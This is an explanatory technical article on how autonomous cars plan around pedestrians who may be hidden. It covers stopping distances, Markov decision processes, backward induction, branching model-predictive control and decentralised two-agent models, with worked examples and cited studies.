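# Decentralised Markov decision processes for autonomous vehicles planning around pedestrians

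## Stopping distance, anticipation and the basic decision model

Suppose an autonomous car is driving along a town street at 50 km/h, and a van at the kerb ahead may be hiding a pedestrian who is about to cross. The car can brake once its sensors detect the pedestrian, or it can slow down before reaching the van so that it has room to stop even if someone suddenly steps out. Slowing down early requires planning under uncertainty. Researchers usually write such problems as Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choices where chance plays a part and every step has a penalty. A decentralised Markov decision process treats the car and the pedestrian as two decision-makers who share an interest in the outcome but see different parts of the street. All of these models depend on the distance the car needs to stop.

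### How far a car travels before it stops

Let v be the car's speed in metres per second, t the delay before the brakes bite, and a the deceleration once they do. During the delay the car covers v·t metres. It then needs v/a seconds to lose its speed, and since its average speed over that time is v/2, it covers another v²/(2a) metres. The stopping distance is the sum:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers 6.94 m during the delay and 13.78 m while braking, so it stops in 20.7 m. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the distances are 4.17 m and 4.96 m, and the car stops in 9.1 m. The braking distance grows with the square of speed. Where the slower car stops, the faster one has barely begun to brake and is still travelling at 46 km/h.

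Half a second is a plausible delay for an automated vehicle. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes two reference drivers based on UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping. The first brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s and stops in nearly the same distances as above. The second waits 0.6 s, takes another 0.6 s to build up to 7.59 m/s², and needs close to 25 m to stop from 50 km/h. Most of the extra distance comes from this build-up, which the simple formula leaves out.

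Human drivers are slower. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 1991 simulator experiment by Lechner and Malaterre in which another car pulled out from the side. Drivers released the accelerator after about 0.8 s and braked after about 1 s, and 80% of them still collided. They reacted faster when they met the event again, so experiments that repeat a surprise probably understate the delay on a real street. Accident reconstruction experts use 0.8 to 1.3 s for braking reactions, according to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* (2024). *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider range, with 0.24 to 1.72 s in a simulation of a child running out, 1.5 s as a common figure for sudden events, and 2.5 s as the cautious allowance in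 American road design.

| Delay and braking | Where the delay comes from | From 50 km/h | From 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 s, 6 m/s² | Regulation 157 reference driver | 20.9 m | 8.7 m |
| 0.5 s, 7 m/s² | Assumed for an automated car | 20.7 m | 9.1 m |
| 1.0 s, 7 m/s² | Human braking in a simulator | 27.7 m | 13.3 m |
| 1.5 s, 7 m/s² | Human, sudden event | 34.6 m | 17.5 m |
| 2.5 s, 7 m/s² | Road-design allowance | 48.5 m | 25.8 m |

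For human drivers, t is not really constant. Marradi and colleagues (2026) put drivers in a simulator where a pedestrian crossed away from any marked crossing, and found longer and more variable reaction times in a 50 km/h scenario than in a 30 km/h one. The pedestrian also appeared closer in the slower scenario, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from that of urgency.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, illustrates how a short delay in braking affects impact speed. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing between two stopped vehicles near a school. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. The road was dry, and the girl reported minor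 injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected her as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 7 m/s², a delay of about 0.3 s would account for the difference in impact speed.

By the same arithmetic, though, a car doing 6 mph needs only another half-metre to stop. An approach less than 1 mph slower would have saved that half-metre, assuming a 0.5 s delay and the girl appearing at the same distance. This is a rough estimate from assumed values, and the NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is also looking at the approach. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it set out to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given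 the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby.

### When a collision becomes possible

Let D be the distance from the front of the car to the nearest point where someone could enter its path before the car has passed. On the street with the van, that point is level with the van's far corner, because the van hides anyone standing beyond it. A collision becomes possible when the stopping distance d is greater than D, even if no one has moved yet. This happens 20.7 m before the corner at 50 km/h and 9.1 m before it at 30 km/h.

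The words "before the car has gone by" matter, because without them every car would have to slow to nothing as it drew level with the van. Suppose the car leaves a gap of w metres between its side and the van, and a pedestrian moves at u metres per second. Someone who comes into view at the corner then needs w/u seconds to reach the car's path. A car x metres away, if it keeps its speed, passes the corner in x/v seconds, and if that is sooner the corner no longer counts. So the car is exposed only between x = v·w/u, where it would just get past in time, and x = d, where it could just stop. That stretch disappears when t + v/(2a) is no more than w/u, which rearranges to:

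v ≤ 2a(w/u − t)

With a gap of 1.5 m and a person walking at 1.5 m/s, the limit is 7 m/s, about 25 km/h. Steering half a metre further out raises it to 42 km/h. For a child running at 3 m/s past the original gap, the limit is zero. The calculation also ignores pedestrians who run into the side of the car. A car that had to be guaranteed to avoid every conceivable pedestrian could hardly use an ordinary street, so planners use probabilities and costs as well as geometry.

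Pre-collision planning means choosing actions while the car can still stop for anyone who might enter its path, that is, while d is no greater than D. Two better-known measures of danger are similar to this one, but neither can replace it.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until impact if both parties keep their present speed and direction. Jeong and colleagues trace it to Hayward in 1972 and compute it as distance divided by closing speed, only where the closing speed is above zero. While the pedestrian stands still behind the van, the projected paths never meet and TTC is undefined. Dividing distance by closing speed would still give a number for a bystander in plain view, even though the two are not on course to collide. If the pedestrian steps straight into the lane when the car is 15 m away at 50 km/h, TTC is first defined at 1.1 s, already below the 2 s threshold at which the slower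 of the two Regulation 157 drivers starts to respond. The car needs about 2.5 s to stop and is already nearly 6 m inside its stopping distance when the pedestrian steps out.

An inevitable collision state is one from which a vehicle will collide whatever it does. *Inevitable collision states* introduced the idea in robotics as a state that a robot should never enter, even where there may be unexpected obstacles. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, explains it with a point moving along a line towards a fixed object. If the gap is shorter than the point's stopping distance, v²/(2a), a collision is inevitable. If the object is itself approaching at speed v_b, the gap must be at least (v + v_b)²/(2a), because the point must stop and then reverse at the object's speed to stay clear of it. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, plots these states on a graph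 of position against speed, where they form a region that widens with the square of speed.

The car 15 m from the van at 50 km/h, with nobody in the road, is not in an inevitable collision state, because the pedestrian may stay put. The step into the road makes the collision inevitable, unless the car has room to swerve or the person jumps back. Fraichard's definition assumes a complete forecast of how everything around the robot will move, so whether a collision is inevitable depends on that forecast, which is uncertain on a street. For vehicles free to steer among obstacles, LaValle writes that planners do not compute the region of inevitable collision states because it is too complicated. For one car braking in one lane, the stopping formula is enough.

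### Reactive, rule-based and anticipatory control

Reactive control, such as automatic emergency braking, responds only to hazards that the sensors have already detected. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the human counterpart as a direct mapping from perception to action, without specific reasoning or planning.

Rule-based control follows hand-written conditions and modes, such as "yield if someone is on the crossing". According to *A survey of decision-making and planning methods for self-driving vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it keeps a car within limits that engineers set in advance, but its decisions can become over-cautious and slow to compute as the number of rules grows.

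Anticipatory control compares actions by their possible consequences, including events that have not yet begun. It can slow the car for a van that might hide a pedestrian, before there is any pedestrian to detect.

These categories partly overlap. A rule of "no more than 25 km/h beside parked vans" is hand-written, but it also lowers the speed before anyone appears. However, the rule reflects the trade-off between the chance of a pedestrian and the time lost on a particular street at a particular hour only if an engineer worked it out beforehand.

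### The street as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) makes the weighing explicit. Its state contains everything that the next step depends on. For the street, the state needs to include only the car's speed, its distance from the van's corner, and whether someone is in the road. The actions might be to keep speed, brake gently, brake hard or accelerate. Time advances in steps of, say, half a second.

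The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. (Here a means an action, not deceleration as above.) The car's own motion follows from mechanics. If it holds 50 km/h, it is 6.9 m closer after half a second. The pedestrian's behaviour is uncertain. With probability p a person steps out during that half-second, and with probability 1 − p nobody does. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A modeller can make this assumption less restrictive by adding information to the state. For example, if someone who has been walking towards the kerb is more likely to continue into the road than someone who has been standing there, the state must include walking speed.

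Each step has a cost c(s, a): a very large one for a collision, usually rising with impact speed, and small ones for lost time and harsh braking. Some papers maximise rewards instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. It differs from a fixed schedule of speeds in that it already includes what to do if someone steps out, so an anticipatory policy has emergency braking inside it. The horizon is the number of future steps, n, over which the planner evaluates a policy, and the best policy is the one with the lowest expected value of

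c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + g(sₙ)

where g is a final cost for the state in which the plan ends. With a finite horizon the best action may also depend on how many steps remain.

Minimising this sum makes the planner anticipate hazards without any special instruction. At 15 m from the corner, at 50 km/h on an empty road, holding speed adds no cost in the present step. But with probability p the next state is one in which every available action ends in an impact, so the sum for holding speed includes p times the cost of that impact. Slowing down earlier takes a little more time but makes that term smaller. Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on p and the costs, and the planner can calculate this by working backwards from the last step.

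At 50 km/h, a planner with a one-second horizon looks 13.9 m ahead, so it will accept a state 18 m from a stationary obstacle even though the car can no longer stop in time. Fraichard shows that a horizon equal to the stopping time is long enough when all objects are fixed. Here that means about 2.5 s from 50 km/h and 1.7 s from 30 km/h. He argues that no finite horizon guarantees safety in general when objects move, but he makes an exception for a horizon that lasts until the vehicle reaches its goal, provided the goal is itself safe. This exception applies to much of what follows, because passing a single van or stopping short of it takes a few seconds.

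This small model makes two assumptions that don't hold on a real street. The first is that the car can see the whole state, so the model accounts for a person hidden behind the van only through p. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) instead keeps a belief, a probability distribution over what the car cannot see. The second is that the pedestrian's behaviour is a matter of chance, although pedestrians also watch the car and make decisions. Fraichard examined museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had moved through crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems, although their methods failed one or more of his safety criteria. He conjectured, in what he called a provocative claim, that they hit nobody only because the people around them kept out of their way. If he was right, p depends partly on how pedestrians respond to the vehicle, and a planner that holds p fixed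 fails to treat the pedestrian as a decision-maker.

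## Planning a few seconds ahead by working backwards

Slowing down for the van is worthwhile only because of what the car can do afterwards, so a planner has to evaluate the later situations before it can evaluate the decision. Backward induction does this by assigning a cost to every state in which the plan could end, then to every state one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The version below keeps the small street model's two simplifying assumptions, that the pedestrian makes no decisions and that the car observes the whole state.

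### The finite-horizon Bellman equation

Suppose a plan covers n steps, numbered k = 0 to n − 1. Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest expected cost from step k to the end of the plan for a car in state s. At the end no decisions remain, so only the final cost counts:

Vₙ(s) = g(s)

For every earlier step,

Vₖ(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₊₁(s′) ]

This is the finite-horizon Bellman equation. The step cost c(s, a) and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) are the same as in the street model. The sum Σ runs over all possible next states and gives the expected cost of all later steps. The minₐ selects the action with the smallest total, which is the action the policy prescribes in state s at step k.

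Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, justify the method with a short argument. Suppose the later part of an optimal policy were not the best way to continue from some state the policy can reach. Replacing it with a better continuation would lower the total cost, so the policy could not have been optimal. The argument relies on the Markov property, because the cost of continuing must depend only on the state, not on how the car got there.

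*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the best action can change with the number of steps left. A car with four seconds left in its plan may gain a great deal by slowing down, but with half a second left, the same car in the same place gains nothing, because any benefit would come after the plan has ended. In a three-step stock-control example that Gammelli and colleagues work through, however, the best rule at every step is to order one item when the shelf is empty.

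### A worked example at 46 metres

A pedestrian might cross the road along a line ahead of the car. When the car is 15 m from this line, she steps into the lane with probability p. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, a car doing 50 km/h has 8.1 m left when it starts braking, and it hits her at about 32 km/h. A car doing 30 km/h stops in 9.1 m.

To be down to 30 km/h in time, the car has to start slowing well before the 15 m point. Easing off at 2 m/s², a rate that passengers would barely notice, takes

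(13.9² − 8.3²) / (2 × 2) ≈ 31 m

so the car must begin 46 m before the line. At that point it can either hold 50 km/h or ease to 30.

Let one unit of cost be the delay that easing causes, which is about 1.8 s including the time to get back up to 50 km/h at the same gentle rate. Suppose a collision at any speed costs 10,000 units, and braking hard and waiting for a pedestrian costs 5. Backward induction then fills in this table from the top down.

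| Where the car is | State | Best action | Expected cost from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the plan | Collision | None left | 10,000 |
| End of the plan | Stopped short of her | None left | 5 |
| End of the plan | Past the line | None left | 0 |
| 15 m before the line | 50 km/h, pedestrian in the lane | No action avoids her | 10,000 |
| 15 m before the line | 50 km/h, empty lane | Keep speed | 0 |
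| 15 m before the line | 30 km/h, pedestrian in the lane | Brake hard | 5 |
| 15 m before the line | 30 km/h, empty lane | Keep speed to the line | 0 |
| 46 m before the line | 50 km/h, empty lane | Depends on p | The smaller of 10,000p and 1 + 5p |

The last row comes from the Bellman equation. Holding speed costs nothing now and leads to the 10,000-unit state with probability p, so its expected cost is 10,000p. Easing costs 1 unit now and leads to the 5-unit state with probability p, so its expected cost is 1 + 5p. Easing has the lower expected cost when p is above 1 in 9,995, or about 1 in 10,000. If the chance of a pedestrian is 1 in 1,000, holding costs 10 units and easing costs 1.005. If it is 1 in 100,000, holding costs 0.1 units, and the policy is to hold speed at 50.

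The threshold is almost the inverse of the cost ratio, so a ratio of a million would lower it to about one in a million. A collision penalty of ten thousand units equals only about five hours of one car's time, which seems low for hitting a person. How to choose the ratio is a separate problem.

Having only two actions also makes caution seem to require a longer delay than it does. The highest speed from which this car can stop in 15 m is 41 km/h. The car could begin slowing to that speed 31 m before the line and would lose less than half a second, about a quarter of the delay from slowing to 30 km/h, so doing this would be worthwhile from a probability of roughly 1 in 40,000. But 41 km/h leaves no margin, whereas at 30 km/h the car has nearly 6 m to spare and could still stop if its brakes took a full second to respond.

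The example also lets the pedestrian appear at only one moment. If she stepped out 5 m ahead, the car would hit her even at 30 km/h. A fuller model gives her some probability of appearing at every step, and the car can then use the same equation to weigh all those moments together.

### How far ahead the plan must reach

At 50 km/h the car takes 2.2 s to get from the 46 m point to the 15 m point. The braking delay adds 0.5 s, and the car then brakes for 0.7 s before it reaches the pedestrian. The impact therefore comes about 3.4 s after the decision that could have prevented it without hard braking.

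If the horizon is shorter than that and the final cost g is zero, the sum leaves out the collision. The computed cost is then zero for holding speed and positive for easing, so the planner holds speed whatever the value of p. The collision comes within the horizon as the car moves forward, but by then the car has to brake harder to slow to 30 km/h.

| Horizon | Distance to the line when the collision enters the plan | Braking needed to reach 30 km/h by the 15 m point |
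|---|---|---|
| 3.4 s | 46 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3.0 s | 40 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 33 m | 3.4 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 26 m | 5.6 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 12 m | Too late |

A horizon of 2.5 s, the stopping time from 50 km/h, is still enough to avoid the collision, but the car has to brake noticeably on an empty road. With a 2 s horizon, it brakes almost as hard as in an emergency, even though a pedestrian will probably never appear. With a 1 s horizon, the planner is effectively a reactive controller, because its calculation includes the collision only after the pedestrian has stepped out.

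The textbook chapter *Online Planning* finds the same pattern in aircraft collision avoidance, where the system advises a pilot to climb or descend. With a 10 s horizon, the advice comes too late to be safe, given how slowly aircraft respond and how uncertain the other aircraft's behaviour is. A 20 s horizon is better, but an earlier warning would still help in some cases. A horizon longer than 40 s brings no further benefit, because no manoeuvre has to start that early.

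One drawback of longer horizons is that forecasts get worse. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg, 2023) describes predictions of how a traffic scene will develop as reliable for only a few seconds. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead may slow down for pedestrians based on guesses.

Planning also takes more computation as the horizon lengthens or the time steps shorten. Covering 3.4 s takes seven half-second steps or fourteen quarter-second ones. With four actions and two events per step, searching forwards through every combination means checking about 2 million sequences for seven steps and 4 trillion for fourteen. Backward induction needs only twice the computation for fourteen steps as for seven, because it values each state once per step, however many routes lead there. However, it has to cover every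 state, including those the car will never visit, and the number of states grows quickly as the model adds pedestrians. Approximate solvers reduce the computation needed.

Coarse time steps can also delay braking. At 50 km/h a car travels 6.9 m in half a second, so a planner that just misses the 46 m point can't act again until 39 m, where the car must brake at 2.6 m/s² instead of 2. The grid of speeds also has to suit the time step. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, divided speed into intervals of 1 m/s and a 60 m path into intervals of 0.5 m. Together with a yes-or-no entry for a crossing pedestrian, this makes about 2,500 states. On such a grid, a quarter-second of braking at 2 m/s² changes the speed by only half an interval, and if the model rounded the result back up, gentle braking would have no effect in the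 model. Thornton's model instead treats the car's movement as slightly random, although the randomness comes entirely from the grid.

### Replanning at every step

A car usually carries out only the first action of its plan, then measures its surroundings again and computes a new plan that reaches one step further ahead. Engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control (MPC).

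Suppose the car begins to slow at 46 m and is down to 41 km/h by 30 m. If its sensors can now see behind the van and nobody is there, the next plan starts with p close to zero. The car discards the rest of the old plan, which would have slowed it to 30 km/h, and speeds up again. If someone is standing at the kerb instead, p goes up and the car keeps slowing.

Replanning takes new information into account, but it cannot make up for a horizon that is too short. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a controller with a short horizon keeps finding acceptable plans until the car is too close to an obstacle to stop.

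One remedy is to use a more accurate final cost g than zero. In the worked example, a plan that ends 15 m from the line at 50 km/h could be given a final cost of 10,000p, taken from the backward calculation. The horizon then only has to reach the 15 m point, 2.2 s away, instead of the impact. If the final costs were exact for every state, a single step of lookahead would be enough. *Online Planning* describes a mixed approach, in which a slow calculation done in advance estimates values for the states where the quick search, run while driving, stops.

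Another remedy restricts where a plan may end. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) requires every plan to finish in a safe set, such as the car standing still in a suitable place. The planner minimises how far the car strays from its intended speed and path over a short horizon, then checks over a longer one only that the car could reach the safe set without hitting anyone. If the planner finds such a plan at the start, it can find one at every later step, because the rest of the previous plan is still available.

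Batkovic and colleagues tested the controller in simulation and on a real vehicle. Its guarantee holds only if new forecasts of where a pedestrian might go never include anywhere that an earlier forecast ruled out. They assume that pedestrians follow the road code, which they admit is a somewhat strict assumption. They also model pedestrians as bounded disturbances with no goals of their own, so the vehicle is the only decision-maker.

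In *MDP-Based High-Level Decision-Making for Combining Safety and Optimality*, Wang, Jiang and Chen (2025) calculate the final cost for overtaking from a simple baseline policy that the car could always fall back on. They do not require the plan to end in a particular set of states.

A horizon that depends on speed can have the opposite problem and become too short when the car slows down. In one of Thornton's simulations, a pedestrian stood on a crosswalk, hidden by a large vehicle that the car had to steer around. The speed policy slowed the car to about 2 m/s. At that speed, the separate steering controller's horizon was too short to contain a path around the vehicle. The car hit nobody, but it crept so close behind the vehicle that it could not get past.

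### One fixed trajectory or a plan that branches

Many receding-horizon controllers reduce computation by planning one sequence of actions at a time. According to *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (2021), such a plan cannot take advantage of the car's ability to react later. The worked example shows how much this matters.

Suppose that at 46 m the planner must fix the car's speeds all the way to the line, whatever the pedestrian does. If it plans 50 km/h throughout, the expected cost is 10,000p. If it plans to ease to 30 km/h and carry on at 30, the car still hits her if she appears, so the cost is 1 + 10,000p. Easing now looks worse than holding speed for every value of p, because all of its value came from the option to brake later. The only other choice is to stop before the line whether or not anyone is there. If that costs 5 units, it becomes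 worthwhile when p is above 1 in 2,000. A planner restricted to fixed trajectories therefore drives past at full speed below that probability and stops for an empty road above it. It never chooses the moderate slowing that backward induction picks from 1 in 10,000 upwards. (If slower impacts cost less, easing regains some of its value.)

A branching plan restores the missing option. It has a shared first part, followed by a separate continuation for each thing the pedestrian might do. Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, write the problem in roughly this form:

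minimise Σₘ p(m) · Cₘ(uₘ), with uₘ(t) = u(t) for every step t < L

Here m is one hypothesis, such as "the nearest pedestrian crosses", p(m) is its probability, uₘ are the accelerations planned for that case, and Cₘ is their cost. The condition on the right makes all the branches share accelerations u for the first L steps, since the true hypothesis is not yet known.

Their planner also differs from the worked example in forbidding collisions in every branch where the pedestrian crosses, however unlikely. The probabilities affect how gently the car slows and how much time it gives up, but the shared part of the plan must always leave room to stop. In the worked example, a collision is only a cost, so the car accepts the risk when p is small enough.

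Phiquepal and Toussaint tested the planner in simulation on a car driving past pedestrians who might cross. Each plan covered 5 s in quarter-second steps, its branches shared the first second, and the car replanned ten times a second. They compared the planner with one that used a single trajectory and assumed every undecided pedestrian would cross, and with an ideal planner that knew in advance who would. Each run simulated 30 minutes of driving. The scores below combine harsh acceleration with departures from the desired speed, so lower is better.

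| Pedestrians per km | Share who cross | Branching plan | Single worst-case plan | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 30.8 (39 km/h) | 65.9 (28 km/h) | 15.5 (45 km/h) |
| 20 | 25% | 73.5 (27 km/h) | 89.8 (21 km/h) | 68.3 (30 km/h) |
| 80 | 1% | 46.5 (31 km/h) | 93.5 (18 km/h) | 18.7 (45 km/h) |
| 80 | 5% | 66.4 (26 km/h) | 103.1 (15 km/h) | 48.3 (36 km/h) |
| 80 | 25% | 115.7 (14 km/h) | 127.6 (10 km/h) | 115.2 (15 km/h) |

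Branching recovered 63% to 96% of the cost difference between the worst-case plan and perfect knowledge. In absolute terms, it helped most when few people crossed. On a busy street where a quarter of pedestrians cross, someone is likely to step out, so even a planner with perfect knowledge drives slowly. Most of the improvement came from the first split. With 80 pedestrians per km and 1% crossing, adding a second branch cut the cost from 93.5 to 53.2, while adding a fifth cut it only from 47.5 to 46.5.

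The single trajectory in this comparison was very cautious. Oliveira and colleagues also test an optimistic planner, in a simulation where the car cannot detect whether a traffic light ahead is red or green until it gets closer. Their robust planner assumes the light is red until the car can see it. Their contingency planner drives as if the light were green and keeps an emergency stop in reserve, but ignores how unpleasant that stop would be. The branching planner accounts for both outcomes and gives each a probability of one half. It did better on average than the robust planner at every frequency of red lights they tried. It roughly matched the contingency planner when red was rare and beat it when red was common, because the contingency planner often had to brake abruptly. A traffic light is a simpler hazard than a pedestrian, since it doesn't react to the car.

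The length of the shared part is a modelling choice. If it is too short, the plan assumes the car will know the pedestrian's intention before its sensors can reveal it. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) postpones commitment by satisfying the constraints of every scenario until the branches separate. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) varied the length of the shared part from 3 to 20 steps and found almost no effect on journey time or safety violations. Longer shared parts took more computing time, and both extremes made the car slightly more cautious. The study settled on 5 steps.

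Phiquepal and Toussaint's planner assumes that the pedestrian's intention becomes fully known when the branches separate. This keeps the calculation small, but the car never plans a movement to find out what someone intends. The planner also keeps p(m) fixed whatever the car does, so it doesn't treat the pedestrian as a second decision-maker. Phiquepal and Toussaint give the example of a pedestrian who becomes more inclined to cross after seeing the car slow down, which their model cannot predict. Frequent replanning helps because the car can respond once the pedestrian's behaviour has changed.

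## Modelling the car and the pedestrian as two separate decision-makers

A decentralised Markov decision process (Dec-MDP) replaces the fixed probability p with a pedestrian who has her own actions, observations and policy. It also assumes that she and the car have the same goal, and that each carries out half of a joint plan. These assumptions suit a team of robots much better than a car and an unfamiliar pedestrian, and planners for cars around pedestrians usually drop at least one.

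### The parts of the model

The usual definition comes from Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which appeared in 2002. With the car as agent 1 and the pedestrian as agent 2, a finite-horizon Dec-MDP is a list of nine parts, or tuple:

⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, n⟩

| Part | Meaning | On the street with the van |
|---|---|---|
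| S | Possible states, with a known starting state | The car's distance and speed, where the pedestrian is, and whether she means to cross |
| A₁, A₂ | Each agent's actions | Car: keep speed, ease off, brake hard. Pedestrian: wait, walk, run |
| P | Chance of each next state, given the present state and both actions | How far each of them moves in half a second |
| R | One reward for both agents together | Minus the time either of them loses, and a very large penalty for a collision |
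| Ω₁, Ω₂ | What each agent might observe | Car: its own motion and anyone its sensors detect. Pedestrian: her own position and intention, and any glimpse of the car |
| O | Chance of each pair of observations | For example, the chance that she notices the car slowing |
| n | Number of steps in the plan | Seven half-second steps to cover about 3.4 s |

The definition also requires joint observability, which means that the two observations combined must always identify the state exactly. They do on this street, because the car measures its own distance and speed, and the pedestrian knows where she is standing and what she intends. Nobody has to combine the observations, and nobody does during the drive, so the car may have no information that she is there.

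Each agent acts on a local policy, a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations that agent might have had. The whole sequence matters, because an old observation can still carry information about the other party. If the car's camera caught her looking towards it two seconds ago, she probably knows it is coming, even if the van hides her now. A joint policy is a pair of local policies, and the best pair has the highest expected value of

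R(s₀, a₁, a₂, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, a₂, s₂) + … + R(sₙ₋₁, a₁, a₂, sₙ)

where a₁ and a₂ are the actions that the two policies give at each step.

Only the execution of the plan is decentralised. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, assume that the agents can share everything while planning but must then act on their own observations. In their example, two robots on a grid cannot see each other and want to meet as soon as possible, and they can agree on anything before setting out. On the street, this would mean that the pedestrian and the car's engineers had met in advance and settled what each side would do in every situation.

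### Neighbouring models

Several related models differ from the Dec-MDP in only one or two parts, and papers on driving do not always keep the names apart.

| Model | Who decides | What each can act on | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint MDP | Car and pedestrian | The whole state | One, shared |
| POMDP | Car only | Its own observations | The car's |
| Dec-MDP | Car and pedestrian | Own observations, which together reveal the state | One, shared |
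| Dec-POMDP | Car and pedestrian | Own observations, which together may leave the state uncertain | One, shared |
| Markov game | Car and pedestrian | Usually the whole state | One for each |

A joint MDP is the easiest two-agent model to solve. Both agents see everything, so one Bellman calculation over pairs of actions finds the best joint policy, just as it would for a single car. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a Dec-MDP becomes a joint MDP if every agent shares everything it observes, at every step and without penalty. A pedestrian cannot share observations this way, though cars with radio links could come close.

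In a POMDP, the pedestrian's intention is a hidden part of the state, and her behaviour is part of the transition probabilities. A Dec-MDP can include the same intention without being "partially observable" in the technical sense, because the pedestrian is one of the agents and observes it. If a second child is standing behind the van, where neither the car nor the pedestrian can see him, their combined observations no longer determine the state, and the model becomes a Dec-POMDP.

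### A one-step example

Suppose the car can keep its speed or yield, the pedestrian can go or wait, and they choose at the same moment. The shared rewards are:

| | She waits | She goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its speed | −1 | −1000 |
| Car yields | −3 | −1 |

Whoever lets the other pass loses a little time, which carries a penalty of 1. If both hold back, they lose more time, and the penalty is 3. The penalty for a collision is 1,000.

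Keep/wait and yield/go both score −1, and nothing scores higher. A planner that controlled both parties could pick either plan and give each party its half, so the tie would do no harm. On the street, the car may be following one plan while the pedestrian follows the other. If she expects the car to yield and the car expects her to wait, the result is −1000. If they make the opposite mistake, both stop and the result is −3. With each side choosing a plan by tossing a coin, the expected reward is

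(−1 − 1 − 1000 − 3) / 4 = −251.25

The car therefore has to treat her choice as uncertain. Let q be the probability that she goes.

- Keeping speed is worth −1·(1 − q) − 1000·q = −1 − 999q.
- Yielding is worth −3·(1 − q) − 1·q = −3 + 2q.

Yielding is better when −3 + 2q is greater than −1 − 999q, which means q > 2/1001, or about 1 in 500. At q = 1%, keeping speed is worth −10.99 and yielding −2.98. At q = 0.1%, keeping speed is worth −2.00 and yielding −3.00, so the car should keep its speed. The threshold is higher than in the example at 46 metres because the collision penalty is smaller and the penalty for yielding unnecessarily is larger.

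The table is symmetrical, so the pedestrian should wait if she thinks the chance of the car keeping its speed is above 2/1001. Two cautious parties who are unsure of each other will therefore both wait, which is safe but is the worst outcome other than a collision.

A convention can settle which plan the two sides follow. At a marked crossing where the law requires cars to give way, both have good reason to expect yield/go. Elsewhere, the car may have to signal its plan through its own movement. Suppose the car acts first, and the pedestrian goes if she thinks it is slowing and waits otherwise, but misjudges it with probability e. The expected reward is then −1 − 999e if the car keeps its speed and −1 − 2e if it yields. These are equal only if she never makes a mistake. At e = 1% they are −10.99 and −1.02, so even under a shared reward, yielding is the better plan for the car at a realistic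 error rate.

### How fast the number of plans grows

A longer Dec-MDP adds steps and observations to this table, and the number of possible policies rises very quickly. Take an agent with three actions and two possible observations per step. It chooses its first action before observing anything. By the second step it has had one of two observations, by the third one of four sequences, and by the fourth one of eight. A four-step policy must name an action for each of these 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 cases, so there are 3¹⁵ local policies, about 14 million. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) gives the general formula,

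|A| to the power (|Ω|ⁿ − 1) / (|Ω| − 1)

where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations. A joint policy pairs one local policy with another, so for two such agents the number is squared.

| Steps | Cases a policy must cover | Local policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 14.3 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
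| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 7 | 127 | 3.9 × 10⁶⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹²¹ |

A computer that checked a billion joint policies a second would need a little over two days to check them all for four steps, and about 12 trillion years for five. The worked example at 46 metres needed seven half-second steps.

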